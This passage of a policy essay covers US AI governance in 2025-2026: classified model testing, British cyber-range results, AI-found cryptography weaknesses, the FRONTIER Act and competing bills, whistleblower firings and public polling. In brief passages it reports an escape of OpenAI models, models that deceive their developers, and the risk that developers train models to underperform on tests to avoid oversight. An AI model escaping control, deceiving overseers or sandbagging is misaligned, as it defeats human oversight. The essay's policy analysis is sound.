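Liu also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria that define trusted partners by what they do. A rural hospital or an electricity company could then see whether it qualified and challenge a refusal. This proposal is easier to adopt because the criteria would not have to name any partner or reveal anything about a model.

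Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that officials could keep the detailed tests classified but publish a rough screen, based on computing power or general capability, so that companies know whether to expect a review. The screen would flag some harmless models, but their developers would lose little if the classified test then cleared them quickly.

### What Britain published

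Britain has continued to publish its test results. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reported that the two OpenAI models took over the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The designers had hardened the network and had not planned any way in, so the models had to do original security research. The median attack with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

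The institute also published the limits of the test, so readers can consider them when judging the result. OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models more access at the start than the testers intended. If the NSA made the same error in a classified test, a developer might face a restriction because of it, and no outside expert could point out the mistake.

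These facts don't reveal how the models broke in. Criminals could learn from the report which model to seek access to, but they would have gained little, because OpenAI had already given both models its highest rating for hacking risk. A hospital or a bank can learn that an attack that once needed a skilled team may soon be very cheap.

GPT-6.2 Astra had been on sale for about two weeks when the results came out. Publication could still help defenders prepare and let voters judge the company, but it could not influence the decision to release the model.

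### The cryptography findings

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding the methods.

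The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Both brought forward their own move to those standards to the first half of 2027. Three days earlier, the NSA had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same move. The Record (December 2026) reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a US briefing, had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use.

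This is a strong case for withholding a method. A flaw in a program usually needs one patch, but a weakness in an algorithm affects every program and device that uses it, and replacing them all takes years. The problem resembles the master-key problem that Shevlane and Dafoe described, except that cryptographers already have a replacement. Secrecy could therefore end once most important systems have switched. Even then, publication might harm people if someone had recorded their encrypted messages earlier.

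Withholding the algorithms' names is harder to defend. If the names were public, network operators would know what to replace first, but skilled mathematicians would also know where to look. Secrecy also does harm, because people guess, and companies had to learn from a newspaper whether the encryption they rely on was broken. According to Bloomingbit (December 2026), Bitcoin's price fell sharply, and the Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

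The New York Times reported in early December that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg (December 2026). The joint statement said the companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but it did not announce a pause.

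The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser replied to the idea of slowing down in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026). Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The announcement supports this argument, since two companies had found weaknesses separately. A pause might prevent a leak, but it would delay the search for other weaknesses that a rival may soon find. It would also give more control over the subject to the NSA, which both breaks and protects codes.

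### Four kinds of secret

These disputes involve four kinds of information, and the security argument for secrecy is much stronger for some than for others.

| Kind of information | Example from 2026 | Security argument for secrecy | When the secrecy could end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous methods | How to attack a weak encryption algorithm | Strong | When people have fixed or replaced what the method attacks |
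| Test content | The tasks in the NSA's benchmark | Fairly strong | When testers retire the tasks |
| Test results | How often a model takes over a simulated network | Usually weak | When the people at risk have had a warning |
| The rules | Who reviews a model, on what criteria and for how long | Weak | At once |

An attacker can use a method directly, which is why Anthropic published only hashes of many unpatched flaws.

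Test tasks deserve protection because developers who know them can train a model to do badly on them and so escape designation without making it any safer, which is an example of Goodhart's law. The tasks may also contain working attacks. But officials can publish the type of task, the number of attempts and the conditions without revealing the tasks, as AISI did.

Officials may have reason to delay publishing a test result by a few weeks if the model's weights are public or defenders have had no warning. They have little reason to withhold it permanently if the model is closed, particularly when its developer advertises the ability that the test found. Withholding results would also do little to hide America's progress from China, because anyone who can use a released model can test it.

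The security argument for withholding the framework is weakest for its rules. An enemy gains nothing from learning that the government has 30 days to examine a model, or that a company may appeal. The administration could answer that it routinely shares secrets with contractors, so showing the framework to a few companies does not prove that publishing it would be harmless. The seven pages may also contain a threshold or describe how officials guard the models they receive. That would justify redacting those passages, as California lets developers do, but not withholding every page.

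Whether to publish the names of trusted partners is harder to decide. A list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking model would help a thief find the least secure one. However, Anthropic named its 11 launch partners in April, when Mythos Preview was the most capable hacking model known, so at least some companies considered the risk acceptable. The government could name the partners that consent and keep the rest secret. It could publish the criteria for choosing partners whether or not it names them.

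## Congress tries to combine the goals, 2025 to 2026

### How the states brought AI back to Congress

Congress did little about AI after the Senate roadmap of 2024, and states began to write their own laws. AI companies disliked having to follow different rules in each state, so they and their allies wanted Congress to override state law. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws, which put almost nothing in their place. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and performers' rights. She then abandoned the deal, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. In the autumn, House leaders tried and failed to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill.

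Senators were less united than the vote suggests. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. Many Republicans still wanted a single national standard, and the debate shifted to what that standard should require.

On 11 December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it found most burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. In the order, Trump also objected that Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false answers. His July order on political neutrality had applied the same argument only to the government's own purchases. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so he also asked his advisers to draft legislation for Congress.

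In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" and rely instead on existing agencies and industry standards, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. This position did not last long. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, and in early June Trump ordered classified testing of new models. The Illinois legislature had just passed its own frontier-model law, SB 315, which requires independent audits. The same week as Trump's order, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act.

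### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

The draft would have applied the states' approach nationally by requiring published safety documents, incident reports, whistleblower protection and outside audits twice a year. It would also have given CAISI a legal basis and $100 million a year. In exchange, it would have barred states from regulating the development of models for three years, while still letting them regulate how models are used. A safety group said the plan did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan noted that the draft gave no federal agency the power to block a model's release.

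The bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July, the FRONTIER Act, does include such a power. In the meantime the Commerce Department had used export controls to take two Anthropic models offline, with a letter that did not explain the danger. Under the new bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", but only by following a procedure that looks like a response to that episode. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the steps:

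1. The secretary may issue a provisional order, which expires after 45 days. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. A final order requires a written finding. It expires after 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.
3. Each order must state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.
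4. Congress receives every order.

The bill would allow a longer suspension than the 18 days imposed on Anthropic's models, but Anthropic would have known what it had to fix. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That protection may be limited, because officials could still use export controls and give a different reason.

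### Who would learn what under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its duties grow with the size of the developer:

- Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A large developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also publish and follow a risk framework and hire an outside auditor every year.
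- A very large developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also hire a licensed "independent verification organization" (IVO) to judge whether its safeguards are adequate.

The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory that sells little, but California's SB 53 would exempt such a laboratory from most of its duties because that law's financial threshold is based only on revenue.

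The bill fixes two faults in the state laws. Developers may redact published documents on much the same grounds as in California, but they must send the unredacted text to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, who can check whether the redactions are justified. Developers must also report any theft of model weights, including thefts that hurt nobody, which California does not require them to report.

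The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also lets developers redact information to protect their "risk-prevention mechanisms", which could cover almost any description of a safeguard. The bill contradicts itself about audit reports. Under one clause, the under secretary receives the redacted version, but another requires an unredacted copy of anything a developer redacts before publication. If a developer supplies a model confidentially for security reasons, it may also delay its public report, as long as the under secretary gets the report. If only an intelligence agency ever uses the model, the public may never see the report.

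The standard that IVOs must apply is harder to fix. They must decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Suppose a model would save ten lives through better medical research but might also help someone carry out an attack that kills 1,000 people. If the chance of the attack is one in 1,000, the expected loss is one life and the model passes. If the chance is one in 50, the expected loss is 20 lives and it fails. Nobody can currently measure these probabilities well enough to tell the two cases apart.

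The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) made a similar criticism of a federal framework that OpenAI had proposed. It said that the framework's severe-risk evaluations, comparable reports and audits relied on methods that do not yet exist. The FRONTIER Act partly deals with this by making each IVO submit its methods for approval. An IVO can lose its licence if its methods become obsolete, or if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards that it had not warned about. This gives IVOs a reason to be strict even though the developer hires them. But the first IVOs will still have to develop much of the science behind these methods themselves.

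### Four bills compared

The FRONTIER Act competes with bills that differ on who should get what information. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make developers submit their most powerful models for government testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which Representatives Anna Eshoo and Don Beyer first introduced in December 2023, is mainly about informing the public. Blackburn outlined a very broad package, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, in December 2025 and released a full draft in March 2026.

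| | FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Foundation model transparency bill (2023 text) | Blackburn's draft | Risk evaluation bill (Hawley and Blumenthal) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What developers disclose | Risk frameworks, model reports, audits, incidents | Training data, methods, limitations, test results | How they manage catastrophic risks | Code, training data and weights, on request |
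| To whom | The public, the Commerce Department, and state attorneys general who opt in | The public and the Federal Trade Commission | Mainly federal agencies | The Energy Department |
| Who tests | Developers, with outside auditors and IVOs checking | Developers or outsiders they choose | Outside auditors for bias, the Energy Department for severe risks | The Energy Department |
| What stays confidential | Redacted passages and incident reports | Mostly for the commission to decide | The Energy Department's classified tests | Classified tests and the material behind them |
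| Alignment and political bias | Developers report models that deceive them; nothing on bias | No rule on values, but data disclosure could reveal bias | Audits for discrimination by political affiliation | Tests for deception and loss of control; civil liberties count as a risk |
| Status in December 2026 | Introduced in July 2026, not enacted | First version lapsed in January 2025, none enacted | Draft, not enacted | Introduced in September 2025, not enacted |

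The risk evaluation bill would give the government the most information and the public the least. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a programme of standardised and classified testing, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, so it has technical staff and experience with secrets. It also has less reason than the NSA to want to keep a dangerous model for its own use. But developers would have to hand over their model weights if the department asked, and a central collection of frontier models would be a very attractive target for spies.

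The risk evaluation bill also defines harm unusually broadly. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the definition includes significant erosion of civil liberties and labour markets. The programme would report to Congress for up to seven years, which would at least give lawmakers regular information. However, the people affected would find it hard to challenge a classified test of how a model affects civil liberties.

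The transparency bill has the opposite weakness. Disclosing training data would help musicians, writers and bias researchers, but a hospital would not learn from it that a new model can break into its network.

Congress is also divided about what kind of bias matters. Blackburn wants auditors to look for discrimination based on political views. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, a Democratic bill, would let people sue over discrimination by algorithms. The FRONTIER Act does not address bias, which probably helped it attract sponsors from both parties. Zweifel-Keegan wrote that bias had become "anathema" to Republicans in this Congress, although a bipartisan House report had discussed it in 2024.

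Some Republicans worry more about officials who influence what models say. The June draft ordered a study of "jawboning", in which officials informally press companies to change their models' output. Representative Harriet Hageman's Preventing AI Censorship Act would let citizens sue over such pressure if it violated their freedom of speech, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). A jawboning study could usefully cover both parties' administrations and might examine, for example, what Commerce Secretary Lutnick meant when he said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

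Committees have advanced some of these ideas. In June the House Science Committee approved Obernolte's separate bill to put CAISI into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). But none of the 11 bills covered in Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) had reached the House floor by 17 September. Steptoe's August tracker of selected bills lists only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 on sexual images published without consent. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

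Overriding state law may be the hardest part to agree on. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on frontier developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Its summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets and does not mention the three-year limit in the June draft. States would keep their laws on how people use AI and on protecting children. Their attorneys general could receive federal incident reports and sue developers for up to $1 million per violation per day, far more than California's cap of $1 million per violation. This is a much better offer to the states than the 2025 moratorium, because stronger federal rules would replace their own. Still, a future Congress or an uninterested under secretary could weaken the federal rules, and the states would have no rules of their own to rely on.

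### AI that helps build the next AI

Most of these bills rely on developers to report a model around the time they release it. Before then, a developer may use the model to write code and run experiments for its successor. If this greatly speeds up research, the public could learn about one generation of models when the company is already well into developing the next.

In October 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models, which would show Washington more of this process. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, noted that the proposal came while a task force under Jay Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, was working out the government's relationship with developers. The security risk depends on how much detail companies disclose. A company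 could report what share of its experiments AI designed without revealing much, but a description of how it organised the work would be valuable to a Chinese competitor. The sensitive details would fit naturally in the confidential summaries of risks from internal use that large developers would send every three months under the FRONTIER Act.

Such information would also be needed to enforce the plan that Dario Amodei of Anthropic published in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei opposes a general pause but wants a law that requires risk assessments and outside testing, places evaluators inside the laboratories, and lets the government block risky training. A developer with a much stronger new model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Nobody could check whether the developer had waited without knowing what the model was doing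 inside the company.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", which means companies shaping regulation for their own benefit. The economist George Stigler argued that this is to be expected, because a few large firms care much more about a rule than millions of voters do. Anthropic could gain from the plan, since it can afford evaluators more easily than a smaller competitor can and would benefit if its rivals had to slow down. But the blocking power and the wait would apply to Anthropic too, and would restrict it more than a company whose models are too weak to qualify. Sacks's objection is a good reason to examine where the thresholds lie and who writes the tests, but it does not show that the duties are mistaken. The danger of capture is also greater under the administration's testing framework, because only the participating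 companies have read it.

The stronger objection is that Congress cannot make Chinese developers wait, so a delay would help them catch up. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 trailed closed models in hacking ability by four to seven months, and a wait of two to three months equals about 30% to 75% of that gap. The actual loss of lead time would be smaller because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait, but it would recur with each much stronger model.

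### Secrecy and government approval in the hearings

Industry witnesses have mostly argued against delay. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing in May 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI, according to The Washington Post. Two years earlier, he had asked the Senate to create an agency to license powerful models. Companies can reasonably change their views as competition grows, but this change shows how much more important staying ahead of China had become.

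The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) made the fullest case against secrecy at a House Homeland Security subcommittee hearing on 4 June 2026. Guariglia (2026) warned in *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D* that government secrecy and companies' commercial secrecy can combine. When an agency uses a private model for surveillance, it may classify that use while the company keeps its training data and algorithm secret. Someone harmed by a mistake would then be unable to get the evidence from either. This resembles Deeks's double black box, with the company's trade secrets as an additional obstacle.

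Guariglia also argued that AI weakens the case for keeping software flaws secret. Agencies that spy on foreign networks sometimes find a flaw and keep it for their own use instead of telling the vendor. The NSA did this with the flaw behind its EternalBlue tool, which hostile hackers later obtained and used. Anyone who searches a program well enough can find the same flaw. As AI makes searching easier, someone else is more likely to find it, so the flaw becomes less valuable to the agency and more dangerous to everyone.

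The argument is persuasive, and the cryptography findings announced six months later support it, but it does not settle when to tell the public. Guariglia recommended sharing newly discovered vulnerabilities with Congress and the public, but acknowledged that many government systems are patched slowly and some cannot be patched at all. For those systems, publication could help attackers for years. It would make more sense for agencies to tell the vendor at once and the public later, as in coordinated disclosure.

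EFF also asked Congress for a law on classification. The president and the agencies largely decide what is secret, and EFF said that they classify too much and protect vendors' information too broadly. As a result, Congress lacks the facts it needs to write a good law. In the dispute over the testing framework, for example, Congress was considering several bills on model testing while the administration withheld its own rules. A statute could guarantee committees access to such rules without requiring anyone to publish a test.

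### The OpenAI dismissals and whistleblowers

Audits and incident reports depend on employees who are willing to speak honestly. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press.

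The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and said the job was to talk to METR. METR had helped investigate the July escape of OpenAI's models at OpenAI's invitation. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

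Both accounts may be partly true. An employee can be right to talk to an evaluator and still share information that the company has good reason to protect, such as details of a weakness that hackers could use. To judge the case, an outsider would have to know what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed, and that information may be sensitive. A court or labour regulator could examine it in private, but only if the law lets the researchers bring a claim.

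The main federal proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and a bipartisan group introduced in May 2025, with Obernolte as a sponsor in the House. It would protect employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law, a substantial danger to public safety or national security, or a security lapse that could let someone steal AI technology. Workers who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and no confidentiality agreement could waive that right. The bill would help both transparency and national security, since employees are often the first to notice that a company guards its weights badly.

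Even so, the bill might not have helped the OpenAI researchers. It protects reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and people inside the company who can deal with the problem. METR, a private organisation, is none of these. California's SB 53 has a similar list of recipients. Because the researchers spoke to METR, they could lose under both the bill and SB 53 even if their account is entirely correct.

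The FRONTIER Act would make this gap more important. It gives auditors and IVOs the right to interview a developer's personnel, but does not appear to protect the people they interview. The June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), included whistleblower protections, but the official summary of the July bill lists none. The sponsors may have preferred to leave this to the separate whistleblower bill. In that case, Congress should add auditors and outside evaluators to that bill's list of protected recipients. Companies would fairly object that an employee could then hand over anything to a friendly organisation. Congress could address most of that concern by protecting only disclosures made through secure channels to evaluators that the company has hired or the law requires.

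### Counting bills by subject

*Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), a study by Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), tries to measure what AI legislation is about. It covers 1,804 bills on AI and automated decisions, 240 federal and 1,564 state, introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. The researchers selected bills by keywords such as "artificial intelligence" and "facial recognition", then used topic modelling, a statistical method that groups texts by the words that tend to occur together. They combined the resulting 12 topics by hand into seven clusters, and a bill could belong to more than one.

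| Cluster | State bills | Federal bills |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic content and generative AI | 497 | 45 |
| AI task forces | 409 | 122 |
| Education | 277 | 58 |
| Consumer protection and system regulation | 288 | 31 |
| Health | 170 | 19 |
| Law enforcement | 133 | 11 |
| Social media safety | 96 | 10 |

None of the clusters is about national security, alignment or frontier models. About half of the federal bills fell into the task-force cluster, which fits the Senate roadmap, where senators often asked committees to explore a question. Transparency appears mostly within consumer protection, where bills require audits, impact assessments or notice to the people affected.

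The analysis does not show that legislators cared little about security. The method finds common vocabulary, so it may hide a few important bills on an unusual subject inside a larger group. Pham and colleagues also left out about 89 budget bills, some of which may have contained defence measures. Presidents made most of the main security rules by order, so a count of bills misses them. The count also gives a proposal for a small advisory panel the same weight as SB 1047. The sample ends before the moratorium vote and before all four bills compared above, except for the first version of the transparency bill.

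### Scoring a law by its aims

Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, tried to measure how strongly a single text relates to each of five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. They interviewed 24 experts, wrote a weighted list of topics for each goal, and assembled 91 "model policies" as examples. In the safety list, testing counts for 25% and whistleblower protection for 10%.

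The instrument cuts a law into overlapping passages of 200 words. Software turns each passage, and each topic on the lists, into a vector, a long series of numbers that represents its meaning. The instrument then computes the cosine similarity between passage and topic, which measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. It keeps the highest similarity for each topic and uses the weights to combine these into a score out of 100 for the goal.

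Safety and national security overlapped heavily in the results. The annual US defence act scored 60 on national security and 53 on safety. The 20 model policies that the researchers chose as examples of safety averaged 53.3 on safety and 54.7 on national security. Carvão and colleagues conclude that the overlap reflects the policies themselves. This is partly right, because protecting a power station from hackers serves both goals. But the lists for both goals include cybersecurity, so some of the overlap comes from how the scoring was designed.

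The EU's AI Act scored 61 on safety and 53 on national security, even though it exempts systems used exclusively for national security. The instrument detects whether a law discusses a subject, but the researchers acknowledge that it cannot distinguish provisions that promote the subject from those that restrict or exempt it. A high score therefore does not show which goal takes priority when two conflict. The instrument also divides transparency between its safety and civil-rights lists instead of scoring it separately.

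The researchers compared their scores with those of commercial chatbots given the same lists. The chatbots tended to focus on a law's most obvious subject. DeepSeek's model, for example, gave the defence act 39 for national security and zero for civil rights. A congressional office that asks a chatbot to summarise a bill's aims could therefore miss a secondary one. The researchers also tested the instrument on 883 other American documents and found similar patterns. On these, the models disagreed mostly about whether a text belonged under safety or national security.

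One national-security expert who answered the survey wanted the security score removed. The expert said the error rates were too high for such serious matters and that transparency conflicted with the "we can't tell you how" nature of the field.

### What the public would trade

Polls come closer to measuring a trade-off because they can make people choose. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technological competition, surveyed 3,128 American adults. They asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Of those surveyed, 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. The survey also found that 72% wanted independent experts to run safety tests.

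The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 adults that autumn. It reported that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or that nobody should ever develop it, and that only 5% supported fast development with little regulation. In October 2026 a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found that most adults thought AI was developing too fast.

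These results are too one-sided to dismiss as sampling error, but the wording probably matters. Gallup grouped data security with safety, so some respondents may have been thinking of their bank details. It described the drawback of rules as slower development and did not mention China. If Gallup had told respondents that a rival's army might get better AI first, the result would probably have been closer. Respondents could also choose slower development without having to decide, as members of Congress do, which company must wait and for how long.

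The three polls measure whether people favor safety over speed, which is only one of the conflicts Congress faces. The pollsters did not ask whether people would accept keeping test results secret to protect them from attackers. The 72% who preferred independent testers may want someone outside the company and the government to check the models, but they did not say whether the testers should publish their findings.
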